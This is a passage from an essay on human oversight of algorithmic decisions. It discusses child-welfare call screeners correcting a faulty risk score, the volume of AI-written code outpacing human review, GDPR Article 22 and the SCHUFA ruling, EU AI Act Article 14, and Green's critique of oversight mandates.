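In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores the workers saw with the correct scores. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those whose displayed score was too low, but only about 30 percent of the others. If they had simply followed the tool, the two rates would have been similar. The workers had noticed signs of risk that the faulty score left out.

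The findings from investigators' visits to the families support the workers' judgement. Among investigated families in the same range of scores, the county later offered services to more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the others.

The workers did less well with scores that were too high. They showed no clear tendency to discount these overestimates, except among the highest scores. They investigated 66 percent of all cases the screen labeled mandatory, and 57 percent of those it labeled mandatory by mistake. Some of the latter investigations may have been sensible anyway, because the score was only one of the things workers had to consider.

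The "correct" score in this comparison is the one the model would have given without the fault, which could itself be a poor guide to the risk. The workers partly made up for a broken model, but this doesn't show that they would have improved on a working one. De-Arteaga and colleagues also studied events after they had happened, so they couldn't change one condition at a time to find out what had helped.

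They do suggest some likely reasons. The workers heard the call itself, which was not part of the model's input. They had time to look up a family's history in the county's records, which still held the correct values. They had also learned the job before the tool arrived, so they knew how to read those records and reach a decision without a score.

Permission to disagree was important, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Polish clerks had it too. If anything, disagreeing was harder for the call workers, since asking a supervisor is at least as awkward as typing a justification. Yet the call workers declined to investigate about a third of the "mandatory" cases. The decisions are too different to compare the rates directly, but a worker who has just heard a caller describe a child's situation can give her supervisor a reason for disagreeing. A Polish clerk who had spent 15 seconds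 on each question may have had little more than a feeling that the profile was wrong.

The county may not be able to rely on this forever. Workers who joined after 2016 have always had a score on the screen, and De-Arteaga and colleagues raise the problem of never-skilling by asking whether these workers would do as well as those who learned without one.

The call workers didn't discover the fault either. They corrected for it one family at a time without knowing it existed. The tool gave no reasons for its scores, so a worker who thought a score was too low couldn't see that the system had entered a zero for, say, a parent's earlier contact with child welfare. Showing workers the inputs might have exposed the fault within days. It might also have persuaded them that they didn't need to look at the original records, and they would then have missed more of the errors. Good reviewers can make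 a faulty system less harmful, but somebody else still has to check the system.

### Code that arrives faster than people can review it

The call workers had time because the number of calls didn't depend on the tool. When an AI produces the work that people have to review, it can produce more than they can read, as has happened to software developers.

Developers usually submit their work as a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes to a program. A colleague reads the changes, may ask for corrections, and approves them before they become part of the product. The colleague is a human in the loop, a role that existed long before AI could write code.

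*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. The company put no limit on spending on AI tools. The average number of pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI.

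The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the average reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| A review by an AI | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests than before, although they reviewed a smaller percentage of the total. Suppose the company used to get 100 pull requests in a given period and now gets 310, and that the "before" figures in the table describe the same early months. People used to comment on about 39 and now comment on about 65. But the number that no person reviews has risen from 11 to about 99, nine times as many.

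Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comments. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but silently approved roughly twice as many pull requests. The records don't show whether a silent reviewer read the code carefully and found nothing to object to, or approved it without reading it. But since an AI had written nearly all the code by the end, they do show that people often approved an AI's work without comment.

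Quality did not drop suddenly. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed about the same or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues point out that these measures detect only problems that surface quickly, and miss code that works today but is hard to change next year. The results are therefore limited evidence that much of the human review had been unnecessary. They also don't measure how many people still understood the product. Developers have traditionally learned about one another's work by reviewing it, and the company now had far more code that none of the author's colleagues had looked at.

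Individual reviewers were not obviously to blame. They gave AI-written pull requests about 9 percent more comments than others by the same author in the same month, and took about 20 percent longer from the first review to the final approval. The company had doubled its target for writing code without setting one for reviewing it. Late in the study, it also began deliberately replacing human review of some pull requests with AI review and automatic approval.

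This was one company with an unusual enthusiasm for AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that publish the code of their AI projects. About 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI had a formal review by someone other than the author, and this share hardly changed over the period. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests that showed signs of AI.

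That gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people account for it. Among what the study calls "fleet operators", apparently people running many agents at once, the share with a human review fell from about 50 percent in early 2024, before such tools were in use, to below 30 percent. These people already worked with less review than others, and AI seems to have widened the difference.

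Code reviewers also use AI. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79 percent of developers had used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review of it, and a quarter had used it to decide which changes deserved their attention. Interviews suggest that some did so because they had so much to review. Most developers (89 percent) said they check whether the AI's comments on a pull request are valid. One described opening the code at the place an AI comment referred to and coming to his own conclusion.

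That is a sensible way to check a comment, but it does not protect against omission errors. A developer who looks only at what the AI flags may never open the file containing a fault it missed.

He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes can go through without human review. To keep human comments on 39 percent of pull requests, the company in their study would have needed comments on about 121 of every 310, nearly twice as many as its reviewers managed. It would have had to find more reviewers, give its existing ones more time, or accept fewer pull requests, and accepting fewer would have meant missing the target that had made the extra review necessary.

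## Legal duties of human oversight and the charge of false assurance

The software company whose AI tools produced code faster than its reviewers could check it was free to decide how much of that code people read. Banks, employers and public bodies often have less freedom, because the law requires a person to take part in certain decisions or to oversee the system that makes them. How much this requirement protects people depends on what that person has to do.

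### When a score is itself the decision

The best-known rule of this kind is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to have a human intervene, give their view and contest the result.

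The word "solely" seems to make Article 22 easy to avoid. A bank could have an employee click "refuse" whenever the computer recommended it, then say that a human had decided. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this harder in December 2023, in a case that Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes as the court's first opportunity to interpret the article.

*OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023) concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad description of its method but, citing trade secrecy, refused to reveal what went into the calculation or how much each item counted. It added that its customers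 made the actual decisions.

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. Everyone accepted that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. The Court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include a score, and it relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. It concluded that when a bank gives a score a determining role, calculating the score is itself an automated decision.

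Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would have been a gap in OQ's legal protection. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. If the bank alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed her this information, and the bank generally would not have had it.

The CJEU's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023) explains that the German court still had to assess whether German law contained a valid exception, so the ruling didn't outlaw credit scoring.

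If a benefits department buys fraud scores from a contractor and its officers refuse nearly everyone with a high score, the score would probably count as the decision, even though an officer signs every refusal. The answer is less clear if the department calculates the scores itself, because the same organisation then holds the information and makes the decision.

### What makes human involvement meaningful

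Regulators had already tried to rule out token human review. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) quotes guidance from European data protection authorities that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The UK's Information Commissioner advised in 2020 that a decision doesn't escape Article 22 just because a human rubber-stamped it.

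Britain has since put this test into statute. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. But the Act also loosened the limits on solely automated decisions. An organisation can now automate most significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

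An officer who must sign off on whatever decision follows from the score is clearly not meaningfully involved. Classification is harder when the officer may override the score but has four minutes for each case and does not know what produced the score.

How often reviewers disagree with an algorithm is, by itself, a bad test of human oversight. According to Green, some official guidance warns that decisions should count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. But suppose an algorithm decides 990 of 1,000 claims correctly and a regulator expects reviewers to overturn at least 50. If they overturn 50, including all ten errors, the other 40 overrides will be mistakes, and accuracy will fall from 99 to 96 percent.

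The Polish clerks' low override rate looked suspicious mainly because they had little time and agreeing was much easier than overriding. A regulator could examine those conditions directly or ask how many planted errors the reviewers had caught.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, goes into more detail about what an overseer needs. It applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, such as those that public authorities use to assess benefit claims. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider, meaning the company that supplies the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

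- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The AI Act is one of the few laws that name a psychological bias, in this case automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal consequences in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, and conclude in the abstract that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can explain the danger in a manual, but the department that uses the system decides whether an officer handles 40 claims a day or 400. The Act does separately require the system's users, which it calls deployers, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

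Awareness is also a weak remedy. In Skitka's simulator, explaining the bias helped students resist wrong advice but not notice what the computer missed.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each wrongly accepts one false match in five, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only one in 25. But two people who see the same blurred photograph and the same confidence score may well make the same mistakes. The rule also doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and in those areas a false match could get an innocent person arrested or turned away at a border.

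These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses of AI listed in the Act's Annex III, including decisions about benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. The regulation's stated reasons are that technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up the bodies that check compliance, which made the burden on companies heavier than expected.

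A high-risk system already in use when the duties begin is exempt from them unless its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An existing benefits model could therefore run until then without meeting Article 14, although Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to it.

The Omnibus also weakened a duty to train staff. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate, and now only have to take measures to support this. But the Omnibus now lets deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This may help oversight more than the training would have, because an organisation with this data can look for discrimination across thousands of decisions, which the hiring and lending professionals described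 earlier could not do.

### What the human is supposed to do

The American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers often fall into the "MABA-MABA trap". The name comes from old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A lawmaker notices that an algorithm is bad at something people are good at, adds a person, and assumes the combination will have the strengths of both. But the combination also has problems that neither has alone, such as automation bias.

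They distinguish nine roles that the law might give the human, of which correcting errors is only one. Others include keeping things going in an emergency, giving reasons, protecting people's dignity, taking responsibility, and simply slowing the process down. One role, the "warm body", exists to preserve somebody's job. A benefits officer would need different things for different roles:

| Role | What the officer would need |
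|---|---|
| Correct errors | Information the algorithm lacks, and the power to override it |
| Take over when the system fails | Regular practice at deciding claims without it |
| Give reasons | An explanation of the flag that she understands |
| Protect the claimant's dignity | Time to listen to him |
| Take responsibility | Real control over the outcome |

A rule that requires only "human review" lets an organisation give the reviewer whichever role is most convenient. A department could appoint an officer to take responsibility, give her no control over the outcome, and say that it had complied. Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone. An officer who only listens to claimants and explains decisions may do valuable work, but nobody should rely on her to catch errors.

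Rules on weapons have the same ambiguity. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, reissued in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require anyone to approve each strike. A commander might exercise her judgement by choosing the area, time and kind of target, then letting the weapon select what it hits.

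Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to agree on elements of a possible international instrument and report to a review conference in 2026. Many participants want to require "meaningful human control". Green notes that this principle has widespread support but no consensus about what it involves.

It could involve several of the roles. Bishop's soldier, who sees that the children's guns are toys, corrects an error. Someone whom a court can punish for an unlawful attack takes responsibility. Some people object to any machine deciding to kill, however accurate, because of what that does to human dignity. An operator with ten seconds to approve each target could be blamed for a massacre they might have had no chance to prevent.

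### Green's argument

The economics researcher Johannes Walter says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea." Green makes the fullest case that this belief is harmful.

He surveyed 41 laws, guidance papers and other documents from around the world that deal with human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, as the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that people keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". These numbers don't show how common each approach is worldwide, because ten of the documents concern American risk assessment tools that Green included because they were controversial. His argument doesn't depend on the numbers, though. It has four steps:

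1. People can't reliably oversee algorithms in the ways these policies expect.
2. So requiring oversight doesn't make a flawed algorithm safe.
3. But it makes the algorithm look safe, so agencies adopt systems that they should have improved or rejected.
4. When such a system does harm, the blame falls on the person overseeing it instead of on those who chose it.

Green first criticises each of the three approaches. An organisation can avoid a ban on "solely" automated decisions by adding a nominal reviewer. A right to human intervention afterwards helps only people who know about it and can afford to pursue it, and they may already have been harmed. Discretion doesn't solve the problem because people tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases. For example, police in London who used live facial recognition thought its matches were correct three times as often as they were.

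The policies that call for "meaningful" oversight don't define it, but Green finds that it generally means the reviewer can disagree with the algorithm, understands it, and weighs all the relevant information without relying on it too much. He objects that most reviewers can already disagree but do it badly, that explanations can make people trust wrong answers, and that automation bias persists even after training.

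Green illustrates the third step with a case about COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult it when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction, because the tool can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to use it if it may never do so.

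The court could reply that the score made no difference in this case but might properly make one in another. Green argues more convincingly that the judges doubted the tool's accuracy and fairness, and that leaving other judges to deal with those doubts didn't improve the tool.

The fourth step is clear in Detroit, where police arrested an innocent man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who said the technology hadn't failed. According to Green, the same chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The detectives did investigate badly, but their superiors had chosen to give them such an unreliable tool. Austria's employment service had a similar defense ready in advance. It praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, but when people objected, it called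 the algorithm a mere "second opinion".

The argument's first step, that people fail at oversight, is true of many systems but too sweeping as a general rule. Green himself mentions the Allegheny County call workers, who corrected many wrong scores. Since he wrote, Angelova's team has found a minority of judges who improve on the algorithm they use, and the fact-checkers in Jain's study improved on their algorithm when they received only the cases it had difficulty with.

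The third step is plausible, but Green supports it only with examples. Nobody seems to have tested whether agencies adopt more bad algorithms when the law requires human oversight than when it doesn't. Agencies may have wanted these systems anyway and added human reviewers to make them easier to defend.

### Institutional oversight, step by step

Green wants agencies to prove their case before they start, but he doesn't want algorithms to run without humans. His proposal has two stages. In the first, the agency writes a report that answers two questions.

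The first question is whether the algorithm is appropriate at all. Some uses would be off limits however accurate they became, and Green gives facial recognition by police as an example. For the rest, the answer depends on how much the decision calls for individual discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy algorithm | Mostly or entirely human decisions | Entirely human decisions |
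| Trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or entirely algorithmic decisions | Mostly or entirely human decisions |

In the two boxes marked "mostly or entirely human", the agency may use the algorithm only as far as rigorous research shows that it helps. An algorithm counts as trustworthy only if it has passed tests of accuracy and fairness for the task and the public can examine its code and training data. The standard is higher when a mistake could do more harm.

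The second question is how people and the algorithm will work together. The agency needs evidence about the two combined, because a good test result for the algorithm alone doesn't show that anyone can oversee it. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are quick and cheap, and then repeating them with the staff who will use the algorithm. The agency must also plan to monitor the system after launch, for example by checking whether staff override the algorithm more often for one racial group than another.

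In the second stage, the agency publishes its report, and the public or an elected body decides whether the agency may go ahead. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A city department that wants to use surveillance technology must describe it in a public report, which the city council discusses at an open meeting before voting. State and federal agencies in the United States could publish their plans, invite comments and explain their responses, as they already do when they make regulations.

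This process might have stopped Robodebt, so that nobody had to catch the same error thousands of times. The scheme's central assumption, that people earn the same amount every fortnight, was simple enough to state in a public report, and any casual worker could have explained why it was wrong.

One weakness of Green's proposal is its standard of evidence. Green would require proof that the algorithm improves human decision-making, which is a test of augmentation. The average human-AI pair in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues would have passed this test, even though it did worse than the better of the two alone. An agency could therefore meet the requirement even if human overseers made its system less accurate. Green would also require evidence that people can perform the oversight expected of them, but this would reveal the problem only if the agency counted the correct answers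 that overseers wrongly changed as well as the errors they caught.

Green's default also favours the existing arrangement, because people usually go on deciding alone until the agency has proved its case. That is reasonable when the fraud model is new and secret, but some human decisions are very bad too, and his process doesn't require an agency to justify those.

### Replies to Green

Some oversight failures look like design faults. The Polish clerks' record, for example, is little evidence of what they could have done with an hour and a telephone. Green accepts that better design could improve oversight, for instance by asking people to decide before they see the algorithm's answer, but he calls how much it could help an open question.

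He is sceptical because agencies usually adopt an algorithm when it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, reports his later remark that people who aren't very good at making predictions are unlikely to be good at evaluating them. This problem is serious when the officer has only the file that the algorithm used, but less so when she can find out something that isn't in it, as the call workers could.

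A city council can decide that a background check is accurate enough to use, but only an official who reviews Catherine Taylor's case can discover that the check was wrong about her. And if the state owes people a hearing for moral reasons, a study that only counts errors will miss part of the hearing's value. An agency could wrongly conclude from such a study that its reviewers were useless and remove the only people a claimant could talk to.

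Institutions can also rubber-stamp decisions. A councillor with thirty technical reports to read before a meeting has the same reasons to approve them without proper scrutiny as an officer with a queue of claims. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, parliament and the courts failed as well as the tax authority. Public review gives people a chance to object, but it doesn't ensure that anyone takes their objections seriously. Green himself describes how 62 civil society organisations called for bans on several uses of AI while the European Commission was drafting the AI Act, yet the Commission's proposal permitted most of those uses.

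These replies allow for both kinds of oversight. An officer can check the facts of a case, which the institution never sees, but has no power to change the rule, which the institution can check. In practice, the dispute is about where to spend limited money and how much human review of an algorithm's decisions should increase trust in it.

### Evidence that could decide the dispute

A benefits department could randomly assign its offices to three arrangements. In the first, the algorithm's decisions would take effect automatically, with a right of appeal. In the second, officers would review the decisions under normal conditions. In the third, officers would have fewer cases, time to phone claimants, and no penalty for disagreeing with the algorithm. Investigators who didn't know what the algorithm or the officer had decided would then establish the truth in a random sample of claims, including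 those where the two had agreed.

If the third group of offices did much better than the others, poor oversight would be largely a design fault, and the law should limit caseloads. If it did no better than the algorithm alone, Green would be right about this kind of decision. The department might still have good reasons to keep the officers for hearings, but it could no longer present them as protection against errors.

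To test institutional oversight, researchers would need to compare cities that require public approval with similar cities that don't. They could count how many systems each city rejected, changed or later withdrew, and how many people were harmed by the systems that stayed in use. A council that approved everything might be approving proposals without scrutiny, or departments might have learned to submit only good ones, so the researchers would also have to find out which plans departments dropped before submitting them.

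We can learn less about hearings from experiments. Experiments could measure how often a claimant tells an official something that changes the decision. But if it were one claimant in 500, people would still disagree about whether the state owed the other 499 a chance to speak.
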